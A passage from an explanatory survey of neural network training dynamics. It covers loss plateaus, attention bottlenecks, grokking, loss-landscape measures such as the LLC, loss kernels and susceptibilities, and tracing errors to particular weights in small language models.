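| Near collapsed units | Noise pulls weights together or to zero | Yes, but it may be noise in the data |
| In a channel | Slope fades as weights grow | Usually very little |
| Across a sharp valley | Steps cancel out | Often, along the valley |

Lowering the learning rate helps distinguish some of these cases. If the loss drops almost immediately, the weights were probably bouncing across a sharp valley. If it drops only after a long delay, the network may be recovering a component that noise had suppressed. Without noise, a network near a saddle should follow the same path but take more steps.

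Even when a network has something left to learn, the length of the delay is a poor measure of how hard that thing is to learn. The two-weight network takes either 3.45 or 6.91 units of time to learn half of the same component, depending only on its starting weights. Comparing delays between tasks is more informative when the networks start from the same weights and use the same learning rate, but a rare pattern and a weak one can still cause the same delay.

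## What forms inside a network while its loss stands still?

A network can build most of a mechanism before there is any visible effect on its loss. The two-weight network behaves a little like this near its saddle, where the product ab grows many times larger while the loss falls only slightly. Researchers have looked for such hidden growth in larger networks by measuring attention during plateaus, altering attention mid-training, and splitting the loss into contributions from different directions in weight space.

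### Attention develops before the loss drops

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained small transformers on tasks with known solutions. In their main task, the network reads 16 random numbers from 1 to 16 and must write the first number followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair. Sums wrap around at 17, so an input that begins 5, 14, 9 has an answer that begins 5, 2, 6. Every training step used 256 new sequences, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising them.

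The loss stayed flat for many steps and then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the network had already learned the easiest part of the task, copying the first number, but it mostly repeated itself in the rest of the answer. After about 50 steps, about 80% of its outputs matched the next one, compared with about 6% in correct answers. Its internal representations of different output positions also became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

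The network had a single attention head, which computes each output from a weighted mix of the tokens so far. To add two numbers, the head has to put most of the weight on those two. Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the weight was in the right places:

share = (Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over correct pairs) / (Σ |Aᵢⱼ| over all pairs)

Here Aᵢⱼ is the weight of token j in the mix for position i. For example, if the two correct numbers had weights of 0.2 and 0.1, with 0.7 spread over the others, the share would be 0.3. During training, the share rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share rose noticeably and the outputs became less repetitive.

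Gopalani and Hu tested whether attention was holding the network back, since this timing alone doesn't show that it was. When they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by 10 from the start, the similarity between representations peaked at only about 0.6, and the network learned the task sooner. Multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 prolonged the plateau. They also took the attention weights and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) from a finished network, held them fixed, and trained the remaining layers from scratch, and the plateau disappeared. When they fixed the finished MLP layer or the embeddings instead, a long plateau remained.

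This is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck in this task, though Gopalani and Hu don't know why it develops so slowly. They saw partial solutions in other tasks too. Networks adding numbers of up to four digits first learned the leading digit of the answer, which is always 0 or 1. An earlier paper, *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* (Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, 2024), describes training a BERT model, an older kind of language model, to fill in missing entries of a matrix. At first the model copied its masked input. Later it predicted the missing entries accurately, and its attention heads came to follow patterns that suited the task.

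Some of the same signs appear early in the training of large language models. Gopalani and Hu gave 100 test questions to Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights. The similarity between the models' representations rose from 0.4–0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600. The collapse of representations therefore isn't limited to toy tasks, but Gopalani and Hu did not intervene on the large models, so their results don't show whether attention was the bottleneck there too.

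### Learning that the name matters

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar bottleneck in a task closer to ordinary language. They trained an eight-layer transformer on short biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. The name came before the attribute in every sentence, so the loss on the attribute measured how well the model had learned that fact about the person. To rule out recitation, they tested the model on wordings that training had not used for that person.

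The model quickly learned how common each attribute value was. Its loss then stayed at the lowest level achievable from these frequencies alone, without information about any individual. With 100 equally common employers, that level would be 4.61. For people in the training data, all of this loss was reducible, so the model still had more to learn. It gradually learned facts about individuals only after the plateau.

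To test the role of attention, Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at various points in training, then made new models use these patterns while learning everything else from scratch. Patterns saved later in the plateau let the new models learn faster, and models given patterns from after the plateau had no plateau of their own. However, patterns from the first 1,000 steps were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the model attended mainly to the words that indicate the type of attribute and little to the name. Attention to the name then increased throughout the plateau.

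Zucchet and colleagues attribute the plateau to the way errors travel back through the network. To learn that James works for Global Dynamics, training has to link an error in predicting the employer to the name earlier in the text. The correction passes through the attention weights, so it mostly goes to irrelevant words if attention to the name is weak. But attention to the name presumably helps little until the network stores something about James. This resembles the saddle in the two-weight network, where each weight grows slowly until the other has grown.

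Another, simpler explanation is that the model may need several biographies of the same person before it can detect that the attributes go with the name. The length of the plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which supports this explanation. But a shortage of examples can't be the only cause, because supplying good attention patterns removed the plateau without adding any data. Attention can't be the only cause either, because recurrent networks, which carry information forward without attention, went through the same phases. The two causes may well work together, because a model that rarely sees the same person twice gets only weak evidence that names matter.

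The plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. Attention that develops on the frequent names presumably works for the rare ones too. After the plateau, however, the uneven mix slowed the learning of facts about rare people, so Zucchet and colleagues got the best results by changing the mix during training.

As soon as the plateau ended and the model learned facts about individuals, it also became overconfident about people who were not in the training data. A confident wrong answer has a higher loss than a guess based on overall frequencies, so the loss on unfamiliar names can rise just as the average loss starts to fall.

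### Splitting the loss by direction

Measuring attention works well when researchers know where it should go. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) wanted to find hidden progress without deciding in advance what to look for. Their method, POLCA, breaks down the change in loss by token and by direction in weight space.

It starts by building a list of directions. At each of a series of checkpoints, a program looks for the direction with the highest curvature that is perpendicular to every direction already on the list, and adds it. Then, for each token, each direction and each interval between checkpoints, it estimates

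change in loss ≈ gm + ½κm²

where m is the distance the weights moved along the direction, and g and κ are the slope and curvature of the token's loss along it. Adding up these changes over time gives each token a separate loss curve for every direction.

Suppose the weights move by 0.1 along one direction, where the slope of a token's loss is −3, and by 0.2 along another, where the slope is 1. If we ignore curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.2. The token's ordinary loss falls by only 0.1, which hides most of the improvement from the first movement.

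Kangaslahti and colleagues discard directions along which the average loss rises, because these mostly reflect the weights bouncing back and forth. Along each remaining direction, they leave out the tokens whose loss rises and group the rest by the shape and timing of their loss curves. A token can belong to different groups along different directions, so the method suits tokens that depend on several skills at once, which Michaud and colleagues call polygenic.

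The first test used a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. This required adding the digits in each position and carrying a 1 when the digits to the right added up to ten or more. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions well, but didn't separate tokens with a carry from those without. In the group with the highest share of carries, 51.4% of the tokens had one. This is hardly better than chance, since with random numbers a carry reaches the tens digit in 45% of sums and the hundreds digit in 49.5%. In POLCA's best group, 97.3% of the tokens had a carry.

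Kangaslahti and colleagues also looked for breakthroughs after the average loss levelled off at around step 1,000. They dated each breakthrough to the point where a curve's slope changed most. Breakthroughs came after step 1,000 in 35.5% of POLCA's groups and in none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

With random directions in place of the sharp ones, the best group still had 90.2% carries, but only 3.1% of groups had late breakthroughs. Finding the skill therefore seems to depend mostly on splitting the loss by direction and less on which directions are used, though the late breakthroughs do depend on that choice. This dependence makes the breakthroughs harder to interpret, because a model's predictions depend on its movement along all the directions together. A sudden fall in loss along one direction could coincide with a rise along others and bring no improvement at that moment.

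In the second test, a transformer with 40 million weights learned from English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that Kangaslahti and colleagues kept, 22 had at least one group they could describe simply by parts of speech. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss fell on noun phrases that rename the noun before them and rose on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. Later, these changes reversed in places. Opposite changes like these can keep the average loss steady while the model learns to tell two constructions apart.

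The groups found in Wikipedia text can't be checked against known answers, as those in addition can. Kangaslahti and colleagues refined the automatic labels by hand after looking at ten typical examples from each group, and they acknowledge that the results are hard to verify. The labels could therefore describe the examples better than what the model learned. The method also needs frequent checkpoints and many curvature calculations, which would take substantial resources for a large model.

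### Grokking

In grokking, the training loss levels off near zero while the network performs poorly on new inputs. Long after the network has fitted its training examples, it abruptly starts to get new ones right. Researchers first reported this in 2022 in networks learning modular arithmetic. Grokking differs from the plateaus that Gopalani and Hu studied, where the network never saw the same data twice and its training loss was still high.

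Neel Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that it is possible to track what happens during the delay. According to a summary by Cullen and colleagues, Nanda's team reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer trained on modular arithmetic and found a circuit that uses Fourier features, which represent numbers as waves. They also proposed progress measures that track how this circuit forms.

Waves are convenient for adding numbers that wrap around at 67. A network can represent x by the angle 2πkx/67, where k is a whole number, and add two numbers by adding their angles. Going up by 67 turns the angle through exactly k full circles, so numbers that are equal after wrapping around have the same angle. Once researchers know which waves the finished network uses, they can measure how strong those waves were at earlier checkpoints. They might find that a network with 2% test accuracy already had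 half of the circuit it needs.

A progress measure of this kind can show that an apparently sudden jump built up gradually, but not why the build-up took so long or why training kept changing a network that already fitted its data.

### Grokking as slow relaxation

*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) compares memorisation to cooling a liquid so quickly that it becomes a glass. The training loss falls before the network can reach a more typical arrangement of weights. The network then drifts towards one very slowly, because the slope of the loss is tiny once the training examples fit.

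To test this, they trained a one-layer transformer on half of the 4,489 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 66. They estimated how much of weight space belongs to networks with each combination of training loss and test accuracy, as Yang and colleagues had done for other networks and tasks. If a barrier separated memorisation from generalisation, networks with intermediate test accuracy should take up much less space than those with low or high accuracy. They found no such drop for x + y or for the harder formula x² + y. At low training loss, most of the space belonged to networks that generalised, but ordinary training spent a long time among the rare networks that did not.

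For a third formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, and neither did the networks that took up the most volume. Networks that learn a general rule therefore don't take up the most volume in every task.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order phase transition, the kind in which a system jumps between two separate states, as water does when it boils. This goes further than their evidence. Their map reduces hundreds of thousands of weights to two numbers, and two networks with almost the same loss and accuracy can be far apart in weight space, so a barrier between them would not show up on the map. The algorithm that produced the map was also guided by the test data, which ordinary training can't use. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) makes the related criticism that the entropy analysis shows generalising solutions are accessible but does not directly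 describe how training reaches them.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues built an optimiser called WanD, which adds noise and pushes the network away from levels of training loss it has already visited often. WanD largely removed the delay between fitting the training data and generalising. However, the network took about 2,000 steps to generalise with both WanD and the standard optimiser AdamW, so WanD seems to have removed the delay mainly by making the network fit the training data later. This fits the glass analogy, since a slowly cooled liquid doesn't become a glass.

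The same experiment counts against the explanation that the network generalises once its weights shrink into a suitable range. Holding the overall size of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) at 30 did remove most of the delay, so small weights can help. But they aren't necessary, because under WanD the network generalised while this size grew to about 175.

The comparison to glass may be too strong. Kerr Winter and Janssen found some glass-like behaviour in neural networks at low temperatures, but no caging. Zhang and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether grokking networks behave like structural glasses. WanD has been tested only on arithmetic and becomes unstable near the point of generalisation.

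### Grokking as a move between basins

Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from one low-loss basin to another with a lower LLC. The LLC can change while the loss stays constant. For example, a loss of x²y⁴ is zero wherever x or y is zero. At the point (0, 1), it rises as the square of the distance in x, so the LLC is 1/2. At (1, 0), it rises as the fourth power of the distance in y, so the LLC is 1/4. The weights can move from the first point to the second through (0, 0) along a path where the loss is always zero. The slope is also zero along this path, so something other than the slope has to move them, such as noise in the training steps or weight decay.

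Cullen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on addition modulo 53, from 100 random initializations. Well after training accuracy had levelled off, the average LLC estimate rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new sums increased sharply. The trace of the Hessian also peaked before this increase. Once both accuracies had levelled off, the LLC continued to fall for a while, but the trace began to rise. The weights were evidently still changing systematically after the networks had learned the task, possibly because weight decay was removing redundant parts and sharpening the rest.

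The fall in the LLC was observed and doesn't follow from the paper's formulas. With K hidden units and numbers that wrap around at p, the LLC should be at most pK/2 for the memorising solution and K(3p − 1)/2 for a typical generalising solution. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the formulas give the generalising solution a higher LLC, while the theory requires it to be lower.

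The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the formula for memorisation treats the first layer's weights as fixed and doesn't count them. The generalising solution could also have a lower LLC than the formula gives if it effectively used fewer than about 340 distinct units. But Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, which suggests that wide networks don't leave most of their units unused. So the measurements support their account better than their mathematics does.

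### Where the two accounts disagree

Both accounts predict that generalising solutions take up more of weight space, but they measure that space differently. Zhang and colleagues add up the volume of all networks with the same scores. The LLC describes how fast the low-loss region around a single solution shrinks as the tolerance falls. Many small, sharp regions could have a large total volume even if each has a high LLC. If grokking took a network into such a group of regions, the glass account would be right about the volume, but the LLC would not fall. Measuring both quantities in the same networks would show whether this happens.

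They also disagree about whether a memorising network is in a basin of its own. Zhang and colleagues expect typical test accuracy to change continuously as the training loss falls. In the Bayesian theory that Cullen and colleagues use, the preferred basin can switch abruptly at a critical number of training examples. These predictions don't strictly conflict, because the first is about a falling loss and the second is about a growing dataset. The Bayesian theory also doesn't predict how long grokking should be delayed, because Cullen and colleagues leave its timing to the dynamics of the optimiser.

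A theory with a real barrier does make such a prediction. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trapped linear networks in states with low accuracy. The networks escaped only when noise carried them over a barrier, after a time that followed the Arrhenius law from chemistry:

escape time ∝ exp(barrier height / noise strength)

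If the barrier is five times the noise strength, halving the noise makes the wait to cross it about 148 times longer. The time needed to drift down a gentle slope should depend far less on noise. One could therefore compare the two explanations by changing the batch size while keeping the learning rate fixed.

Ersoy and Wiesner reproduced delays that differed by a factor of 100, along with a typical grokking curve. Their result shows that barriers can cause grokking in linear networks, but not that they do in the transformers where Zhang and colleagues found no gap. Different networks may well grok for different reasons.

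### Stages in the LLC

Grokking is unusual, and most language models never see their data often enough to memorise all of it first. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), by Jesse Hoogland and colleagues, applies the LLC to more ordinary training, tracking it in transformers in two learning settings alongside their test loss, internal structure and behaviour. According to Cullen and colleagues' summary of the results, changes in the LLC curve of small language models corresponded to emerging linguistic abilities and helped to show when certain circuits began to form.

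The induction head is the best-known structure whose formation researchers would like to date in this way. It is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Its formation can cause a visible drop in the loss, so the LLC would be most useful for structures that form without such a drop.

Hoogland and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence of a link between degeneracy and development. That caution seems right, because the LLC is a single number for the whole network and many things change at once during training. When Ji and colleagues compared curvature with the importance of individual parts of Pythia-1B, most of the agreement over time came from a trend that all the parts shared. A match in timing between the LLC and a new ability could have a similar cause. Showing that a particular circuit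 changed the LLC would require delaying or preventing the circuit's formation and checking whether the change in the LLC is also delayed or prevented, much as Gopalani and Hu did with attention.

### Predicting a transition before it happens

In most of these experiments, researchers knew when the transition had occurred and then looked for earlier changes. Gopalani and Hu's measure requires knowing the correct attention pattern, and Fourier-based measures require reverse-engineering a trained network. The LLC requires neither, and in Cullen and colleagues' networks it peaked before accuracy on new sums jumped. But researchers can't be sure the LLC has peaked until it falls, and it could peak in a network that never generalises.

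Some researchers aim to predict transitions before they happen. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites a 2024 workshop paper, "Predicting grokking long before it happens", and *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) cites a 2026 paper on early-warning signals in the loss landscape. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists forecasting among the possible uses of studying how models learn. It also reports calls for claims in the field to be falsifiable. A forecast meets that standard more easily than a match found afterwards, because it can turn out to be wrong.

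A fair test would fix the warning signal and its threshold in advance, then apply them to new training runs with unknown outcomes. It should include tasks like x³ + xy² + y, on which the network never generalises, because a signal that also appears there would be a false alarm. Forecasting a language model's abilities is harder because nobody has a complete list of those it might acquire.

The biography experiments come closest to a forecast. If a plateau lasts 2,000 steps with 10,000 people in the data, the near-proportional relationship that Zucchet and colleagues found suggests it would last about 4,000 steps with 20,000. But this prediction is based on the number of people in the data, not on any measurement from inside the network.

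## Can a badly predicted input be traced to particular weights?

To link an input to weights, researchers change the weights slightly and record how the loss on that input responds. This can show which inputs depend on the same parts of a network, and sometimes which parts those are. But it works best for structure the network already has, which is a serious limitation if the network predicts an input badly because it lacks the relevant structure. The data also shape the loss landscape, and some kinds of example make it much steeper than others.

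### Uncertain words and steep directions

Some language models train at a constant learning rate for most of the run, then at a sharply falling one. The loss improves slowly during the constant phase and drops steeply at the end. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, explain this with the river-valley picture, in which the weights bounce between steep sides while drifting along the river. In their analysis, this bouncing adds to the loss in proportion to the learning rate, so cutting the rate to a tenth removes about nine tenths of the extra loss and reveals the progress along the river.

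They found signs of such a valley in a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two checkpoints from the constant phase, but fell smoothly along the line from the start of the final phase to its end.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the steep sides come from words that are hard to predict, and the river from nearly certain ones, such as facts. To show how this could happen, they invented a language in which each city has its own mix of residents' names, and the model predicts a resident's name from the city. The model is just a table with a separate score for every combination of city and name. At the best setting of the scores, the curvatures for a city add up to

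1 − Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of residents with name j. If two names are equally common, the sum is 0.5. If 99% of residents are called Ken and the rest share one other name, it is 0.02. All the cities appear equally often, so this flatness has nothing to do with rarity.

In this language, the data cause the curvature, because changing a city's mix of names changes only the steepness of that city's scores. But the problem is easy here because the table gives each city its own weights. In a real network, predictions for different inputs share weights.

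Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-2 on sentences in this language, once at a constant learning rate and once at a falling one. Lowering the rate reduced the loss more for cities with more varied names, with a rank correlation of 0.388. For cities where nearly everyone had the same name, the average loss ended up slightly higher than at the constant rate. Because Wen and colleagues chose the names, this is good evidence that uncertainty affects how much a falling learning rate helps. However, the experiment did not compare curvatures, so the role of steep directions in GPT-2 is an inference.

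A steep direction also doesn't show that the uncertainty is irreducible. In the table model, the curvature always depends on the model's own probabilities, and it matches the formula above only once those are correct. A model that starts by giving ten names a probability of 0.1 each has a total curvature of 0.9 for every city, including one where everyone is called Ken. The average slope distinguishes these cases, because it is zero for a city where the ten names are equally common but pushes Ken's score up for the city where everyone has that name. However, most contexts in real text occur only once, so this average is usually unavailable.

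### Groups that need opposite changes

A direction can also be steep because moving the weights along it lowers the loss on some examples and raises it on others. Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, give the example of photographs with a bright blue sky. Many of them show planes, so early in training an image classifier learns to associate sky with "plane". Strengthening that association lowers the loss on planes but raises it on birds photographed against a blue sky.

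Suppose sky in an image produces a strong internal signal of 10, and a single weight w turns it into an output of 10w. The right output is 1 for planes and −1 for everything else, and the loss is half the squared error. At w = 0, sky images with and without planes both have a loss of 0.5, with slopes of −10 and 10 respectively. If the two groups are the same size, the slopes cancel and w stays at 0, even though every sky image is badly predicted. Moving w to 0.1 lowers the loss on planes to 0 but raises it on the others to 2. If 1% of all images contain sky, this raises the average loss over the dataset by only 0.005.

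Rosenfeld and Risteski looked for such groups by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. At a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had just risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye. One pair of groups was cars and trucks, which both have wheels and headlights. They found similar pairs in text, where a colon may come before either "the" or a new line. The losses of paired groups swung in opposite directions, often by growing amounts, until the overall loss spiked.

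The selected images had far more curvature along the network's sharpest direction than random ones did. This is weak evidence that they cause the sharpness, because images chosen for large changes in loss are likely to be sensitive to the weights anyway. Rosenfeld and Risteski ran a better test by passing a plain block of sky colour through the network during training. The network's internal response to the block grew quickly, and its predictions then swung towards and away from "plane", as their explanation predicted. They also proved that opposing signals can produce rising sharpness in a simple two-layer linear network.

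Rosenfeld and Risteski conjecture that these groups directly cause the edge of stability, a phase of training when the top curvature stays near the largest value the learning rate allows. That seems plausible, but the timing of the swings and spikes alone doesn't establish it. A test would be to remove the sky images, or give them all the same label, and check whether the curvature falls.

In the ResNet-18, after the first few training steps, the sharpest direction lay almost entirely in the first convolutional layer, which processes the raw pixels. In a small text transformer, it was concentrated in the embeddings, though less strongly. This narrows the search to a layer but not to the weights behind any particular error, since the same first layer processes many kinds of image.

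The invented cities and the sky photographs both produce steep directions because the network treats inputs with different right answers alike. No better answer exists for the cities, whereas planes and birds can be told apart but the network hasn't yet learned how. A steep direction therefore shows a conflict, but not whether the network could learn to resolve it.

### Losses that rise and fall together

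Instead of starting from steep directions, one can start from the inputs and ask which of them respond to the same changes in the weights. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, draw samples of low-loss weights near the trained ones, as researchers do to estimate the LLC. They record the loss on each example at every sample and calculate the covariance for each pair of examples:

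K(z, z′) = average of [ℓ(z) − mean ℓ(z)] × [ℓ(z′) − mean ℓ(z′)]

Here ℓ(z) is the loss on example z, and the averages run over the sampled weights. The table of these values for all pairs is the loss kernel. Take three examples and four samples:

| Sampled weights | Loss on A | Loss on B | Loss on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

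The mean losses for A, B and C are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7. A and B are both below their means at samples 1 and 3 and above them at samples 2 and 4, and their covariance is 0.02. Dividing by their standard deviations, 0.1 and 0.2, gives a correlation of 1. For A and C, the products of the deviations are 0.02, −0.02, −0.02 and 0.02, so their covariance is zero, as is that of B and C. Unlike the mean losses alone, the covariances show that changes in the weights that affect A also affect B but have no consistent effect on C.

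The covariance can also be negative, as in the sky example, where small changes to w move the losses on planes and on other images in opposite directions. A covariance of zero doesn't prove that two examples use separate weights. If one loss rises steadily as a weight increases and the other rises equally on both sides of the weight's trained value, their covariance can be zero even though both losses depend on that weight.

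Adam and colleagues first tested the method on a small transformer that had learned addition and division modulo 97, with separate symbols for the two tasks. The kernel separated 10,000 problems into an addition group, a division group, and a small group in which the number being divided was zero. The covariance between an addition problem and a division problem was close to zero, as theory predicts when tasks use separate weights. The separate symbols made this an easy case, and Adam and colleagues say they don't know enough about the model's internals to confirm that the mechanisms are separate.

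They then applied the kernel to Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The kernel's structure broadly matched the standard hierarchy of ImageNet's classes. Animals separated from objects, with fruit and vegetables in between, and there were smaller groups of dogs, primates and birds. Some images were also close because they had similar colours, textures or shapes. The kernel had no coherent structure before training. During training, broad groups such as animals appeared before finer ones such as dogs.

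This is convincing evidence that the kernel reflects something the network learned rather than just similarities in the images. But it only shows that two inputs depend on the same changes to the weights. The samples move all the weights at once, so the evidence doesn't show where in the network those changes matter.

### Which parts of the network respond

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, add location by measuring how each component of a network, such as an attention head, responds to a small shift in the data. They call this response a susceptibility. For component C and a token y that follows context x, it is

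χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ(x, y) − L]

where ℓ(x, y) is the loss on that token, L is the average loss over all the data, and φ is the rise in L when only C's weights move away from their trained values. Up to a constant factor, this covariance equals the rate at which the average φ would change if the data contained slightly more of that token in that context. One can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without retraining the network.

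As a simplified example, suppose we vary only one attention head, and three samples of its weights raise the average loss by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. At the same samples, the loss on one token rises by 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which gives a susceptibility of −0.013. The loss on another token changes by 0, −0.1 and −0.2, which gives 0.013. Damaging the head worsens the model's prediction of the first token and improves its prediction of the second, so the head probably helps to predict the first and hinders prediction of the second. Baker and colleagues call these expression and suppression. They subtract each head's average susceptibility over all tokens before reading the sign, so a head expresses or suppresses a token only relative to other tokens.

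They tested this on a transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads in two layers. Earlier studies had disabled the heads one at a time to find out what each of them does. Baker and colleagues instead collected the susceptibilities of the heads for thousands of tokens and used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a table. They did this separately for each layer:

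| Pattern | Share of variation in layers 1 and 2 | Token groups that stood out | Heads that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% and 99.1% | Starts and ends of words | All about equally |
| 2 | 1.8% and 0.4% | Repeated sequences, word endings | The induction circuit |
| 3 | 0.7% and 0.1% | Closing brackets | Five heads, three of them known to match brackets |

The induction circuit consists of induction heads and the earlier heads that supply them with information. Pattern 2 had one sign on all five heads in the circuit and the opposite sign on the other 11. This held in four models trained from different random starting points. Baker and colleagues calculated the pattern without using the earlier results, so the agreement is strong evidence that susceptibilities can locate a real mechanism. The bracket result is less clear, as they acknowledge. Knowing what to look for also helped them,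 since someone studying an unfamiliar model might easily overlook a pattern that makes up 0.4% of the variation.

The susceptibilities correlated very little with the loss on each token, so knowing that a token has a high loss barely helps to predict which heads will respond to it. Baker and colleagues consider sampling quality their method's main limitation and note that every component needs its own samples.

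In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights. They calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text and grouped tokens that produced similar responses across the heads into 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers checked the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens.

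The clusters reflected how tokens were used as well as how they were spelled. An asterisk used for multiplication fell into different clusters from one used to format text. The words "will", "must", "should" and "would" shared a cluster when they followed a subject. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched a feature found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into many parts that are each rarely active. The autoencoders came from Pythia-70M, a larger model in the same family, so an exact match was unlikely.

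### Choosing data to build a structure

If susceptibilities really measure how data affect a network's structure, it should be possible to use them in reverse. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, collect them in a matrix χ and write

change in structure = χ × change in data

They then solve for the smallest change in the data that would produce the structural change they want. If a component's response to one pattern in the data has a strength of 2, shifting its structural measure by 0.1 takes a data change of 0.05. If the strength is only 0.01, it takes a data change of 10, which is far too large for a formula meant for small changes. If the response is zero, no change in the data would produce the shift, according to the formula.

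Wang and Murfet used the link Baker and colleagues had found between repeated sequences and the induction circuit. When they made the tokens most strongly tied to the circuit count more in training, the circuit formed sooner, and when they made those tokens count less, it formed later or not at all. This is causal evidence, because they changed the data and the structure changed. The result isn't very surprising, though, because more training on a pattern helps a network learn it.

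Their other experiment is more interesting because it concerns two solutions that fit the training data equally well. A transformer classifies sequences of brackets, and it can check either that they are properly nested or just that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The sequence ")(" has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested. If the training data contain no such sequences, both methods reach perfect accuracy, and the training loss can't show which one the network has learned. The network may still fail badly on new inputs.

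Bayesian theory favours the solution with the lower LLC here, so Wang and Murfet looked for training examples that would raise the unwanted solution's LLC more than the other's. These turned out to be sequences that were almost nested or almost equal in number. Retraining with suitably altered data changed the share of networks that learned each solution.

So susceptibilities can predict which data will influence a choice between known solutions. The argument still has two gaps. The equation describes very small changes in the data, but the experiments retrain whole networks. The argument also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as Bayesian learning, which Wang and Murfet call a hypothesis. Their results support that hypothesis for small networks on simple tasks.

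### A weight that only raises the loss

In a small enough model, researchers can trace part of an error to a single connection. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic studied a transformer with one layer and 2.9 million weights. They rewrote it as a list of about 331 million "virtual weights". Each gives the direct effect of one thing, such as a token or an internal feature, on another, such as the score of a possible next token.

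One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which appears in capitals in the training data. After the token "IN", the correct continuation is "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it increases the loss.

Such weights probably exist because the model has to pass information about 4,096 possible tokens through a list of 256 numbers. Suppose the list had just two numbers, and three next tokens had scores equal to the first number, the second number, and their sum. If the model writes (1, 0) for some input to raise the first token's score, it also raises the third token's score by 1, even if the third token never follows that input. Turner and colleagues call a connection that is useless or harmful in this way an interference weight.

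They distinguish the size of a virtual weight from its effectiveness, which is roughly how much it changes the model's output probabilities. If a weight raises the score of a single token by s, and the token has probability p, its effectiveness in that context is about

½ s² p(1 − p)

With s = 2, this is 0.18 for a token with probability 0.1 but only 0.00002 for one with probability 0.00001. The "utions" weight is large but has little effect, because other parts of the model make that continuation very unlikely. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN".

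Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness, the average rise in loss when they removed a weight. In the sample they tested, the most effective weights were all helpful, while those with moderate effects were a mix of helpful and harmful. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01.

Helpfulness is the most direct causal evidence that any of these methods provides, because it comes from removing the weight in question. The small loss that the "utions" weight causes is reducible in principle, but it is a side effect of fitting many useful connections into limited space, so it doesn't show that the model has failed to learn a regularity. Nobody can delete only this weight from the real model, because a virtual weight is a product of several of the model's matrices, and changing those would change many other connections.

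Most errors also depend on more than one connection. Even the model's correct prediction of "E" depends on all three routes by which information reaches the output. One route gives its highest score to " Mrs", another to "ely" and the third to "ATION", but the model predicts "E" because all three give it a fairly high score. If the model had predicted "E" badly, the cause might have been too low a score from each route rather than a particular weight.

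### Can these methods find what is missing?

Sampling nearby weights can reveal a distinction that a network makes, but it is much harder to find one that the network should make and doesn't. The model in the earlier example gives "left" a probability of 0.5 both in a record of coin tosses and in a strictly alternating list. If changes to its weights move this probability to 0.4 or 0.6 in both texts together, the loss on "left" varies between 0.92 and 0.51 in both, with a correlation of 1, and every component has the same susceptibility to both tokens. These measurements correctly show that the model treats the texts alike, but they would be the same for two records of coin tosses, where there is nothing more to learn.

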